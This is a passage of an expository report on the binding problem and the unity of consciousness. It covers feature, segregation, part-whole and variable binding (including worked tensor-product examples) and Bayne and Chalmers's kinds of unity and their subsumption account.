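# The several binding problems and which of them bear on the unity of consciousness

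## What binding means and what the unity of consciousness means

In neuroscience, psychology and the philosophy of mind, the binding problem is how a system that registers the properties of things separately, such as colour in one place and shape in another, comes to represent or experience them together. The name covers several problems. Some concern information processing: how a system divides a scene into objects, ties each feature to the right object, relates parts to wholes, and assigns contents to roles such as agent and patient. Another concerns how a single experience can include many contents. Philosophers discuss this last problem as the unity of consciousness, a phrase that also has several meanings. A system's contents can be united in one of these ways but not in another, so it matters which binding problem and which kind of unity is under discussion.

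### Four units and two scenes

The feature-binding problem is easiest to see in a network of just four units, one each for red, blue, square and circle. Each unit switches on whenever its feature is in view. If we list their activity in that order, with 1 for on and 0 for off, a red square gives (1,0,1,0) and a blue circle gives (0,1,0,1). Shown together, they turn on every unit, giving (1,1,1,1). A blue square gives (0,1,1,0) and a red circle gives (1,0,0,1), but the two together also give (1,1,1,1). Anything downstream that depends on these four units alone, however sophisticated, therefore gets the same input from both scenes and cannot distinguish them.

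In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, von der Malsburg credits Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, with an example in which four units represent a triangle, a square, anything in the upper half of the visual field and anything in the lower half. An output neuron meant to detect a square in the upper half fires whenever the "square" and "upper" units are active together, so a triangle above a square sets it off by mistake. The underlying problem, which von der Malsburg calls the superposition catastrophe, is that the features of several objects fuse into one indistinct whole. People who see a display too briefly make the same type of error, reporting features in the wrong combinations.

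With one object in view, each of the four possible objects produces a different pattern, so no confusion can arise. Confusion becomes possible when there is a second object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with two lists. The feature code F records which features are present in a scene, and the object code O records which objects are present, where an object is a particular combination of features. Anyone who knows O can work out F, but knowing F is not always enough to work out O. In the four-unit case, seven different sets of objects produce (1,1,1,1): the two pairs above, the four sets of three objects, and the set of all four.

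Huang and colleagues then define the binding information in a representation Z as I(O;Z), the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about O. If the two scenes in the example are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about which is present, and the activity of the four units removes none of it. A second measure, I(O;Z|F), counts only the information Z carries about the objects beyond what the feature code F gives. In the four-unit network, Z is the feature code, so this quantity is zero no matter which scenes the network receives.

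Adding a fifth unit that responds only to red squares distinguishes the two scenes, since the first now gives (1,1,1,1,1) and the second gives (1,1,1,1,0). A realistic system could not have a separate unit for every combination, because combinations multiply far faster than neurons do. In *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, O'Reilly and Busby argue that one unit can instead cover several combinations. They take three colours and three shapes and list eighteen two-object scenes, which fall into nine pairs that six feature units cannot separate. A single extra unit, responding to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle, separates all nine. They don't think such units are the whole answer for the brain, and they give selective attention a part as well. But the example shows that binding of this sort is an engineering problem with solutions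 that can be written down and checked.

### Two senses of "conscious"

Nothing so far involves experience. Bringing it in requires separating two meanings of "conscious", and the usual starting point is Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you have a toothache or see red. A state is access-conscious when its content is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight of the three because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. Access is a functional notion, since whether a content is accessible depends on what the rest of the system can do with it.

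Block uses two cases to argue that phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness could each at least conceivably occur without the other. In the first, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. The second case starts from blindsight, in which patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of the visual field yet guess correctly about some of what is there. Block imagines a patient who has learned to prompt these guesses unaided, so that the knowledge of a line in the blind field comes to mind without any visual experience of it. The patient would have access to the content, but the perceptual state would not be phenomenally conscious. Block does not claim that any such patient exists.

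The distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness is still disputed. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, argue that phenomenality and access are both necessary for consciousness, so a state that meets only one condition is unconscious. Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction*, replies that this builds access into the definition of consciousness, when the disputed question is whether experience can occur without access. Phillips seems right, since a stipulated definition can't settle that question. But the two sides agree on enough for the study of unity. Mudrik and colleagues accept that the two concepts differ and that access does not logically entail experience, and one of their examples is an AI system that has access to its internal states without thereby being conscious.

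### Six kinds of unity in one scene

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised April 2025) illustrates the kinds of unity with a single scene. Mary sits in her car at a red light while a long line of protesters crosses in front of her. The steering wheel is warm under her fingers, "Goodnight Irene" is playing on the radio, and she thinks that it's a good day. Bayne and Chalmers's *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (2003) draws most of the same distinctions, often more sharply, and its definitions fit Mary's case just as well.

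Two states have subject unity when they belong to the same subject at the same time, as all of these states of Mary's do. Bayne and Chalmers quickly set this kind of unity aside because all of a subject's states at a time have it by definition, and we learn nothing about consciousness from saying so.

Objectual unity is more demanding. Mary sees the colour, shape and motion of the car in front as belonging to one thing. This unity depends on how her experience presents things, so the car need not exist and could be a hallucination. Perceiving a single object is also not enough. If an echo made the car's engine seem to come from behind her, she would see and hear the same car, but nothing in her experience would tie the noise to it, and objectual unity would be missing. Objectual unity is the kind closest to the four-unit example, and Bayne and Chalmers describe the binding problem as in large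 part the problem of how it is possible. It only unites features experienced as belonging to the same object. The warmth of the wheel and the tune on the radio do not belong to any one object, which is why many philosophers look further for whatever unifies everything Mary experiences at that moment.

Spatial unity covers more of Mary's experiences, but not all of them. She experiences the wheel and the protesters as located in the same space. Bayne and Chalmers require that each state represent something spatially and that the states present their objects as spatially related to one another, as when Mary experiences the wheel as nearer to her than the crossing. Her thought that it's a good day has no obvious location in that space.

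Access unity concerns what Mary can do with her states. She can report both what she sees and what she hears, and use both in reasoning. Representational unity concerns how the contents of those states fit together. When Mary reports that people are crossing while a song plays, she has the same non-inferential access to the conjunction as to either half. She does not seem to report the sight and the sound separately and then infer that both are present.

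The last kind of unity is phenomenal unity. There is something it is like for Mary to see the protesters and something it is like for her to hear the song, and there is also something it is like for her to see the protesters *while* hearing the song. Bayne and Chalmers deny that this is trivial. Anybody who is in state A and in state B is automatically in the state A-and-B, but they argue that it doesn't automatically follow that there is anything it is like to be in A-and-B. They point to the philosopher Susan Hurley, who took seriously the possibility of a partly unified consciousness, in which two experiences are each unified with a third but not with each other. Bayne and Chalmers doubt that this is possible, but they treat the disagreement as substantive.

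### Two versions of access unity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines access unity less strictly than Bayne and Chalmers do. In the encyclopedia, states are access-unified when their contents are accessible to the same consuming systems, meaning the systems that use contents in report, reasoning and the like. For Bayne and Chalmers, a state with the content P and a state with the content Q are access-unified only if the conjunction P∧Q is itself available for report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour, whether or not it is used on a given occasion.

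A system with a bottleneck can meet the encyclopedia's condition and fail the stricter one. Suppose P and Q can each reach the speech system, but only through a channel with room for one of them at a time. Each is then available to the same system, but their conjunction is not. Bayne and Chalmers think something like this happened in a 1960 experiment by the psychologist George Sperling. By their account, Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for 250 milliseconds, and after the letters vanished, a tone indicated which row subjects should report. On average they got 3.3 of the four letters right, whichever row it was. When they had to report the whole display, they got 4.5 of the twelve letters right. Any single row therefore seems to have been available, which makes roughly ten letters across the three rows, but not all three rows together.

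Bayne and Chalmers allow that Sperling's subjects may have had access to the whole array and lost it by reporting. Their argument would still hold, because a cognitive system could reasonably be built with a bottleneck even if Sperling's subjects didn't have one. In such a system, P and Q could each be available when P∧Q is not, so the availability of each does not entail the availability of their conjunction.

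The stricter version comes close to what the encyclopedia calls representational unity, since both require access to the conjunction, but representational unity also restricts how the conjunction is reached. Suppose a machine in Mary's place has a camera that writes to one log and a microphone that writes to another. If its speech module can read either log, but only one at a time and with no memory of the other, the machine has the encyclopedia's access unity but no access to the conjunction. Suppose it then gains a small memory and a rule to write down "P and Q" if one log contains P and the other contains Q. The machine can now report the conjunction, and whether that satisfies Bayne and Chalmers depends on how strictly one takes their remark that the access must be direct. It still lacks representational unity, because it reaches the conjunction only by inference from its two halves.

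In *The Phenomenal Field* (2010), Bayne uses "representational unity" more broadly, for any integration of contents, and treats it as a matter of degree. It includes the integration of features into objects and objects into scenes, and even the consistency of a person's thoughts with one another. Feature binding is then already a form of representational unity, so it makes little sense to ask whether a network could bind features and have no representational unity at all. The rest of this report uses the encyclopedia's narrower sense, which leaves that question open.

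### A test that does not assume consciousness

The narrower definition yields a working test for any two contents, P and Q, that a system can use. The test is whether P∧Q is available to the system as directly as P and Q are, without inference.

The standard is comparative, so if the system takes several slow processing steps to access P, it may take as many to access the conjunction. The test also depends on what counts as inference, since every network computes whatever it represents. One workable definition is that a system infers the conjunction when it derives it from P and Q after accessing each of them, as the machine with two logs does. Processing that happens before either content becomes available does not count against the system. It also makes sense to apply the test pair by pair, because Bayne and Chalmers point out that the conjunction of *everything* a subject has access to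 might be too complex for anyone to report. Requiring access to that conjunction would therefore fail nearly every system for uninteresting reasons.

Let P be "something is red" and Q be "something is square". Their conjunction is true of both scenes in the four-unit example, and a downstream system that reads the red and square units together immediately has that conjunction. The four units don't represent the stronger content "some one thing is both red and square". So a system can fail to bind features and still conjoin contents. Nor does successful binding guarantee the conjunction. A network might correctly represent each of a red square and a blue circle, but "a red square and a blue circle" might not be available to it as directly as each is alone.

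Evidence that the information exists somewhere in a network is also not enough to show representational unity, which requires that the information be available to the system itself. Huang and colleagues measure binding information by training a separate decoder, called a probe, on a model's internal activity, and they warn that a probe may recover information that the model's own readout cannot access.

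None of this mentions experience, although the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concern conscious states. Suppose Mary had a philosophical zombie duplicate, a being that functions exactly as she does but has no experience. According to the encyclopedia, there is a coherent sense in which subject unity, access unity and representational unity apply to the duplicate as well. It too could report the crossing and the song together without inferring the conjunction. Phenomenal unity does not apply, because a being with no experiences cannot have something it is like to have two of them at once.

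A philosopher can use the test without believing that zombies are possible. Block thinks it is conceivable that a robot could be computationally identical to a person and lack experience, but he calls that view very controversial. A philosopher who rejects it will say that any being that functioned exactly like Mary would be conscious. But that philosopher can still find out whether P∧Q is directly available to a system before deciding whether the system is conscious, and would get the same answer about availability as Block.

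But the result supports few conclusions about experience without an added theory. The encyclopedia entry suggests that the functional kinds of unity lose some of their "philosophical thickness" when cut off from phenomenal unity, though it notes that this is a substantive thesis it has no room to defend. Bayne argues in *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis* (2010) that we cannot infer the structure of a creature's consciousness directly from its behaviour. The inference requires bridging principles that link consciousness to cognitive and behavioural capacities, and Bayne expects people to contest every one of them.

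## Segregation, feature, part-whole and variable binding as different tasks

Suppose a network receives a picture of a red T to the left of a blue L. To represent the scene fully, it has to sort the pixels into two letters, assign red to the T and blue to the L, identify which bars make up each letter, and represent that the T is to the left of the L and not the reverse. These are all forms of computational binding because they are defined by how the network processes and uses information. Each task has its own formal structure and characteristic error.

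### Segregation

Segregation divides an input into separate things. Formally, it produces a partition, a set of groups such that every pixel belongs to exactly one group. The picture of the two letters should be divided into three groups, one for each letter and one for the background. Trying every possible partition is impractical because the number of partitions grows too quickly with the number of pixels. Four pixels can be partitioned in 15 ways, and ten pixels in 115,975.

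*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a common shortcut that treats the image as a graph. Each pixel is a node, and the link between two neighbouring pixels is stronger the more alike they are. For example, if four pixels in a row have brightness 9, 8, 2 and 1, and the strength of each link is 10 minus the difference in brightness, the links have strengths 9, 4 and 9. Cutting the weakest link leaves the two bright pixels in one group and the two dark pixels in the other. For whole images, the normalized cuts method looks for a division that makes pixels alike within groups and unlike between them.

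Neural networks can also learn to segregate objects. *Neural Expectation Maximization*, by Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, models an image as a mixture of components, each meant to capture one object. The network assigns each pixel mainly to the component that predicts it best, revises each component to fit its pixels, and repeats the two steps. It therefore groups the pixels and builds a representation of each object at the same time.

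The characteristic error in segregation is a wrong boundary, which merges two things or splits one. Greff and colleagues give the example of a photograph of two camouflaged geckos on a branch. The geckos' skin looks like bark, so a viewer could merge them with the branch. Something also covers part of the larger gecko, so a viewer could mistake its visible pieces for separate things. What counts as an error also depends on the task. It helps to treat a stack of chairs as one object when moving it to another room, but counting the chairs requires separating them.

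### Feature binding

Feature binding requires representing that a single thing is both F and G (∃x(Fx∧Gx)). The four feature units could represent only the weaker claim that something is F and something is G (∃xFx∧∃xGx). In the picture of the two letters, something is red and something is an L, but nothing is a red L.

In people, the characteristic error is an illusory conjunction, a report that pairs features of different objects. Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, describes a classic experiment in which Treisman and Schmidt briefly showed people two digits with a few coloured letters between them. The main task was to report the digits, and the secondary task was to report the letters and their colours. People sometimes reported a letter in another letter's colour. For example, someone might report a brown T when the display held a blue T and a brown R. They had apparently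 registered the features correctly but combined them wrongly.

The most direct mechanism is a conjunction-coding unit, like the fifth unit that responded only to red squares. To detect a red T in the top left corner, the unit takes input from a detector for red and a detector for T-shapes, and its threshold is high enough that neither can activate it alone. Both detectors must respond only to that corner, or the unit will produce the same error as Rosenblatt's output neuron.

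Covering every combination of 10 colours, 10 shapes and 100 places takes 10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 such units, while separate units for each colour, shape and place would number only 120. Adding ten directions of motion raises those figures to 100,000 and 130. Roelfsema accepts that visual cortex contains many neurons that respond to conjunctions, such as red vertical lines, but argues that there are more possible conjunctions than neurons.

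The neuroscientists Ghose and Maunsell have disputed that argument for the brain. As Velik (2012) reports in *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts*, they calculated how many neurons the visual cortex would need to represent every visual perception that people can distinguish, and concluded that the combinatorial explosion is not really a problem. But the number of neurons is not the only objection to conjunction units. Yu and Lau (2023), in *The Binding Problem 2.0*, point out that people can bind combinations they have never met before, and can represent two nearly identical objects as two. A unit that is on whenever a red T is present gives the same signal for one red T as for two. Making the units specific to places solves that, but requires many more units.

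Brain imaging gives another reason to doubt that the brain relies mainly on conjunction units. Taylor and Xu presented imaging work at the Vision Sciences Society symposium *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century* (2026). Nearly every region they examined along the human ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, carried information about both colour and form, but these regions generally did not carry information about particular conjunctions of the two. Because a scanner pools the activity of very many neurons, the result is compatible with a scattering of conjunction neurons.

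Shared location maps need fewer units. One map registers the colour at each place in the visual field and another registers the shape. To bind them, the system selects a place, reads both maps there and joins the results. With the numbers above, the colour map needs 10 × 100 units and the shape map needs the same, for a total of 2,000. Motion would add 1,000 units instead of multiplying the total by ten. In Treisman's feature integration theory, attention selects the place. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind* describes three steps in her theory: the brain shifts the window of attention around an object, suppresses features from elsewhere, and binds the features that remain.

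Some computational work supports giving location this role. At the same symposium, Sereno and Han compared maps of location, identity, luminance and orientation in artificial networks that had to recognise objects with all four attributes. When the attributes were independent of one another, a location map was always best for constraining the binding.

The main objection to location maps is that sharing a place is different from belonging to one object. Two overlapping outlines can cross at the same place, and the features of one giraffe are spread over many places. Isbister, Eguchi and colleagues (2018), in *A new approach to solving the feature-binding problem in primate vision*, add that working through one place at a time is slow and an animal would do better to bind features across the whole visual field at once.

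Synchronous firing distinguishes objects by when their units fire. Given a red square and a blue circle, the four-unit network alternates between (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1) if the units for each object fire together, at a different moment from the other object's units. Given a blue square and a red circle, it alternates between (0,1,1,0) and (1,0,0,1). A downstream neuron that responds only to spikes arriving together can then distinguish the scenes. The same four units can represent both objects without extra units for combinations of features.

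Early recordings seemed to support synchrony as the brain's method of binding. Neurons in the primary visual cortex of cats fired in closer synchrony when they responded to one long bar than when they responded to two short ones. But Roelfsema argues that later evidence rules the theory out. Synchrony in the gamma range, the fast rhythm that the theory relied on, fades to nothing over a few millimetres of cortex, while neurons that respond to the head and legs of one giraffe can be centimetres apart. When monkeys had to trace one curve mentally and ignore another, synchrony between neurons was weak, and in one monkey it was absent. It was also no stronger when the neurons responded to the same curve than when they responded to different curves. Velik, following Ghose and Maunsell, raises the more general objection that synchrony could at most signal which features belong together after something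 else has worked that out.

These findings count against synchrony in visual cortex. They don't show that an engineer couldn't build a network that binds by timing.

Roelfsema's preferred mechanism is firing-rate enhancement. Neurons that respond to part of an attended object fire faster, and the increase spreads to neurons whose features are connected to that part, aligned with it or similar to it, until it covers the whole object. In the four-unit network, attending to the red square might change (1,1,1,1) to (2,1,2,1), and attending to the blue square in the other scene would give (1,2,2,1). But attending to both objects at once gives (2,2,2,2) in either scene, so the ambiguity returns. A higher rate can distinguish one group from everything else, while synchrony could distinguish several groups from one another. A system that uses rates can process objects one at a time, but it then needs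 a memory that keeps the earlier results separate.

### Part-whole binding

A T and an L have the same parts, one horizontal bar and one vertical bar. Isbister and colleagues use the two letters to ask how the visual system represents which bars belong to which letter. The answer has the structure of a tree, with the scene at the top, the two letters below it, and two bars below each letter. Every link is an ordered relation, because the bar is part of the T but not the reverse. Each letter's two bars also stand in an ordered relation to each other. The horizontal bar is at the top of a T and at the bottom of an L, so a list of parts would not distinguish the letters.

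The tree can go much deeper. Isbister and colleagues quote the psychologists Duncan and Humphreys, who describe a body that divides into head, torso and limbs, and a hand that divides into palm and fingers. A scene can also have more than one tree. Greff and colleagues give the example of a page of text, which divides into lines or into sentences. A sentence can run over several lines and a line can hold parts of two sentences, so neither division fits inside the other.

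Isbister and colleagues defend a mechanism based on "binding neurons", which receive input from both a neuron for a part and a neuron for a whole. The mechanism relies on signals taking different times to travel between neurons. Suppose a neuron for a particular bar fires and helps make the T neuron fire 5 milliseconds later. If the bar neuron's signal takes 8 milliseconds to reach the binding neuron and the T neuron's signal takes 3, the two arrive together and the binding neuron fires, which represents that this bar is part of the T. Bars of the L do not help drive the T neuron, so their signals would coincide with the T neuron's only by accident. During training, a learning rule strengthens connections whose signals arrive just before the receiving neuron fires, and this selects useful delays from an initially random set.

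Support for this account comes mainly from simulations. Isbister and colleagues themselves point out a problem with some of the earlier simulations, which is that two neurons that both fire rapidly in response to the same stimulus can seem to have a repeating pattern of delays even if their spikes are timed randomly. A binding neuron is also a kind of conjunction unit that pairs a part with a whole, so this account again raises the question of how many such units the brain would need.

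In part-whole binding, the characteristic error is attaching a part to the wrong whole. *The Binding Problem(s)* (Feldman, 2010) describes an experiment in which people briefly saw several Ps and Qs in random orientations. About 10% of the time they saw an R that was not there, presumably because the tail of a Q had been joined to a P.

### Variable binding

"John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same people and the same relation but differ in who fills which role. In the first, John is the agent (the one who loves) and Mary is the patient (the one he loves). Variable binding assigns fillers to roles, so its formal structure is a function from roles to fillers, and its characteristic error is role reversal. The assignment has to be temporary, because the next sentence may reverse it, and any suitable filler has to be able to take any role.

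Variable binding cannot rely on a dedicated unit for each whole sentence. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* (van der Velde and de Kamps, 2015) cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English-sized vocabularies allow at least 10²⁰ sentences of up to 20 words. People can say who did what to whom in almost any of these sentences, although they have met very few of them before.

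Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, sets out a general solution to variable binding. One group of units represents the filler and another represents the role. A third group has one "binding unit" for each pairing of a filler unit with a role unit, and each binding unit's activity is the product of the activities of its pair. The network represents several bindings together by adding their patterns of activity.

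In an example with two filler units and two role units, John is the pattern (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the agent role is (1, 1) and the patient role is (1, −1). The example omits the verb because it is the same in both sentences. To bind John to the agent role, the network multiplies each number in John's pattern by each number in the agent pattern, which gives a matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2).

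| Sentence | Agent binding | Patient binding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, −3), (1, −1) | (4, −2), (3, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (2, −2) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |

Because of the multiplication, the two sentences get different matrices. Adding the patterns for John and Mary instead would give (4, 3) for both sentences, and adding the two role patterns as well would give (6, 3) for both.

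To recover the agent from "John loves Mary", the network multiplies the matrix by the agent pattern. The first row gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2 and the second gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Dividing by 2, which is the agent pattern multiplied by itself, turns (2, 4) into (1, 2), the pattern for John. The same steps applied to the other matrix give (6, 2) and then (3, 1), the pattern for Mary. The patient drops out each time because the agent and patient patterns are orthogonal (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0).

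Roles can be read exactly as long as their patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, even if they aren't orthogonal. With agent (1, 0) and patient (1, 1), for instance, multiplying the matrix by (1, −1) recovers the agent, because that vector's dot product is 1 with the agent pattern and 0 with the patient pattern. But two role units allow only two independent patterns, so reading all three roles in "John gives Mary a book" exactly would take a third unit.

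The method also has a limit that more units for the same roles would not remove. Suppose the network adds the matrix for "John loves Mary" to the matrix for "Bill loves Sue". The total would be the same for "John loves Sue" and "Bill loves Mary", because both pairs of sentences contain the same four bindings. Smolensky notes the equivalent problem for two-letter strings, and points out that no choice of patterns for the bindings avoids it. This is the superposition catastrophe again, with sentences instead of objects. A network can avoid it by binding each sentence to a further role, such as "first statement" or "second statement", before adding them together.

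### Why solving one task leaves others unsolved

A network could divide the picture of the red T and blue L into the right regions, and register that red and blue are both present, without representing which region is red. It would have solved segregation but not feature binding. If both letters were black, a network could bind the right colour, orientation and place to each of the four bars without representing which two bars make up the T, so it would still lack part-whole binding. Part-whole binding would not be enough for variable binding, which assigns roles such as lover and loved. A part-whole tree that contains John and Mary in one scene, each with the right limbs, is the same whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John.

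Yu and Lau observe that some models represent "the cat chased the mouse" by binding the role CHASER to the filler CAT. The role is correct, but CAT is a type and the sentence is about a particular cat. If two cats are present, the binding does not specify which one did the chasing. Yu and Lau think the mind needs indexicals to specify the individual. These are pointers that stand for an individual and have no descriptive content of their own. A pointer could link "yellow", "naughty" and "chaser" to one cat without implying anything about cats in general. Yu and Lau leave open whether the brain implements pointers with dedicated neurons or with synchrony.

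Success at a later task also doesn't guarantee success at an earlier one. The tensor-product network starts with ready-made patterns for John and Mary, so some other process must already have picked them out. But feature binding may not always depend on picking out objects. The philosopher Quilty-Dunn argued at the Vision Sciences Society symposium that vision has several ways to bind features, and that some of them work outside attention without attributing the features to an object. On that view, binding features to objects is especially useful for verbal report, while other forms of binding serve processes within vision.

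One mechanism can still serve several tasks. If one pattern in Smolensky's scheme stands for colour and the other for shape, a binding unit can directly represent that something has both a given colour and a given shape, ∃x(Fx∧Gx). With two red squares in view, the activity of the unit for red and square would be 2, so it would also represent their number. Using the scheme for another task requires different fillers and roles, and the network needs a source for them.

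### Three lists of binding problems

Researchers have divided the field differently, partly because they wanted to explain different things. Treisman's *The Binding Problem* (1996) deals with perception. The brain codes the parts and properties of objects in a distributed way, so it needs some mechanism to bind the information about each object and distinguish it from information about others. This problem includes segregation, feature binding and part-whole binding. Her candidate mechanisms include conjunction cells, spatial attention and synchronised firing.

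Feldman's list includes problems outside perception. His 2010 draft lists three binding problems: feature binding, variable binding and the subjective unity of perception. Feldman (2012), announcing the review that appeared in 2013, adds general coordination and says that the four have different computational and neural requirements. To explain coordination, he compares the brain in the draft to a company, which can act as a unit although nobody in it understands everything it does, and infers that coherent behaviour does not require the unified perception that people experience. He regarded feature binding as fairly well understood, since people usually fixate one item of interest at a time. Models of variable binding were ingenious but had no experimental confirmation, and he thought science offered no account of subjective unity.

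Greff and colleagues want to build networks that generalise as people do. They adapt a division from a later paper by Treisman to distinguish the problems of segregation, representation and composition. Representation means keeping the information about each object together and separate from the rest, which is roughly feature binding. Composition means building larger structures out of objects and relations, and it includes variable binding. Part-whole binding falls under both segregation, which can produce objects within objects, and composition, which uses "is part of" as one of its relations. They mention the unity of experience only in a footnote, as another use of the term "binding problem".

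Feldman also disagrees with Greff and colleagues about how far the problems share a solution. Greff and colleagues believe all the information-processing problems need a general way to bind information dynamically, though they admit it is unclear how to build one. The tensor product gives their view some support, since it can bind both colours to shapes and people to roles. But a shared operation does not make the tasks the same, and a network that has the operation may apply it to one task but not another.

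Van der Velde and de Kamps accept Feldman's decision to separate the problems but reject his account of variable binding. Feldman argued that existing connections cannot bind new combinations, such as those in a sentence about a granddaughter with the unfamiliar name Sonnet. He concluded that the brain must use a temporary label, such as synchrony, and his main example was Shruti, a model of reasoning. In Shruti, the unit for John fires in time with the unit for "giver", Mary with "recipient" and the book with "given object". Van der Velde and de Kamps reply that this timing only activates a "fact node" that already exists for "John gives Mary a book". "Mary gives John a book" needs its own fact node. Shruti therefore can't handle the new sentences Feldman wanted to explain, because it has no nodes for them.

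They also question what synchrony can do on its own. Someone outside an office building at night can see that the lights are on in rooms 1, 6 and 8, but a person working in room 6 would have to contact the other rooms to know this. Similarly, a scientist may see that two neurons fire together, but their synchrony makes no difference to the rest of the network unless some connection carries signals from both to a place where their timing matters.

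That is a strong reply to Feldman's use of Shruti, and it also applies to any label that only an outside observer can read. But it does not show that every synchrony model must have a separate node for each proposition. Smolensky's example supports the wider point that new bindings don't need new connections, because the same four binding units represent "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and they could represent "Sonnet loves John" once the filler units had a pattern for Sonnet.

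### Three uses of "combination"

The word "combination" has three different meanings in discussions of binding. In work on neural networks, it usually means composing entities, as when a network represents John, Mary and the relation of loving in one structure. Whether a network can do this is a question about its representations and how it can use them.

In discussions of consciousness, "combination" can mean the joining of contents in one experience, as when someone sees protesters while hearing a song. From here on, the word has this meaning unless qualified. In *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, Revonsuo distinguishes formulations of the binding problem that concern this joining from those that don't mention consciousness.

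Panpsychists, who hold that consciousness is present in the basic constituents of the world, face the subject combination problem of explaining how small subjects could combine into a larger one, such as a person. *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* links this problem closely to phenomenal binding, but the two differ in whether the experiences already belong to one subject. When Mary sees the crossing and hears the song, both experiences are already hers, and the question is what unites them. If one person saw the crossing and another heard the song, combining the subjects would mean forming a single subject out of two.

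## The view that binding explains only the unity of single objects

Mary experiences the tune on the radio together with the warmth of the steering wheel, although they belong to different objects. Bayne and Chalmers base their account of unity on such pairs of experiences. If they are right, a theory of how the brain binds features could explain how Mary experiences the car in front as one thing, but not how she experiences everything together.

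### Two halves of the binding problem

Bayne and Chalmers treat the binding problem as largely the problem of objectual unity, which they divide into access unity and phenomenal unity. Suppose someone sees a red square. The person has objectual access unity if "there is a red square" is available for report and reasoning, along with "there is something red" and "there is a square". The person has objectual phenomenal unity if they experience the redness and the squareness as aspects of one thing.

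An account of objectual access unity has to explain how the brain combines colour and shape information that it represents in different areas, so that someone looking at a red square and a blue circle doesn't report a blue square and a red circle. Bayne and Chalmers call this a sort of engineering problem. Proposed solutions include conjunction units, location maps and synchronous firing. An account of objectual phenomenal unity has to explain how we *experience* the colour and the shape as belonging to one object. Someone could solve the engineering problem completely and still not know why anyone experiences the combined information. Bayne and Chalmers conclude that the two problems are at least conceptually distinct, which leaves open whether one brain mechanism solves both.

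They apply the same distinction to wider kinds of unity, including what they call "subsumptive" unity, which can hold between any two conscious states, whatever those states are about.

| Kind of unity | Access version | Phenomenal version |
|---|---|---|
| Objectual | You can report a red square | You experience the redness and squareness as aspects of one thing |
| Spatial | You can report that the car is to the left of the tree | You experience the car and the tree in one space |
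| Subsumptive | You can report the book and the pain together | There is something it is like to see the book while feeling the pain |

### Why a shared object or a shared space is not enough

Most pairs of experiences have no objectual unity. The colour of a book and the shape of a car belong to different objects, and a bird's song and a sharp pain do not seem to concern the same object. If someone sees five objects and registers four features of each, the 20 features form 190 pairs, and only 30 of those pairs belong to a single object. Even if the brain bound every feature correctly, the other 160 pairs would have no objectual unity.

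Spatial unity covers more of our experience, since we see everything in one visual space and usually hear sounds as coming from somewhere in it. But Bayne and Chalmers point out that melancholy does not obviously represent anything as having a location, and that a thought about philosophy may have no spatial content. One could reply that people feel melancholy in the body, perhaps as a heaviness in the chest, but it is harder to give a similar reply for a thought about philosophy.

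### One experience that includes the others

Bayne and Chalmers propose that two conscious states are phenomenally unified when a single conscious state subsumes both. They leave subsumption partly intuitive, but say that how a subsumed state feels is one aspect of how the subsuming state feels. They also suggest a possible definition, on which state A subsumes state B when having both feels no different from having A. By this definition, Mary's experience of seeing the protesters while hearing the song subsumes her experience of the song, because it already includes the song.

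In *Phenomenal Unity* (2010), Bayne develops this into the claim that experiences are unified because they are parts of a single experience. He defends it against two regress arguments from the philosopher Michael Tye. Tye's first argument is that if Mary's experience of the song is unified with her total experience, a still larger experience must subsume both, and so on without end. Bayne answers that everything is a part of itself, so her total experience already subsumes both. Tye's second argument is that Mary must experience the unity relation itself, or it would make no difference to what her experience is like, and that something would then have to unify this experience with the rest. Bayne replies that unity is a way of experiencing, not another thing she experiences.

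Bayne and Chalmers state the unity thesis in terms of subsumption. The total version is that, necessarily, a conscious subject at any time has one phenomenal state that subsumes all the others. The pairwise version requires only that for any two of a subject's phenomenal states, some state subsumes both.

The pairwise version looks much weaker, but it also implies a total state for any finite number of experiences. Suppose Mary sees the crossing, hears the song and feels the warmth of the wheel. By the pairwise thesis, she has a state that subsumes the sight and the song. That state is also one of her phenomenal states, so by the same thesis she has a further state that subsumes both it and the warmth. Since subsumption is transitive, this further state subsumes all three experiences. The same steps work for any finite number, though they do not guarantee a total state for an infinite set.

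Bayne and Chalmers compare phenomenal states with beliefs to show that the unity thesis is not trivial. Someone can believe P and believe Q in separate "compartments" of the mind without believing P∧Q. The thesis implies that experiences differ from beliefs in this respect.

Their positive case is that it is difficult or impossible to imagine having two experiences at once when there is nothing it is like to have both. They treat this as some evidence, not proof. Bayne's *Motivating the Unity Thesis* likewise traces the appeal of the thesis largely to introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons to doubt that introspection can settle the matter. Introspection may be unable to detect disunity, and it may even unify experiences that were separate before the person attended to them.

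### Sperling's letters

Bayne and Chalmers use Sperling's experiment to argue that access unity can fail while phenomenal unity holds. If they are right, there is reason to study the two separately.

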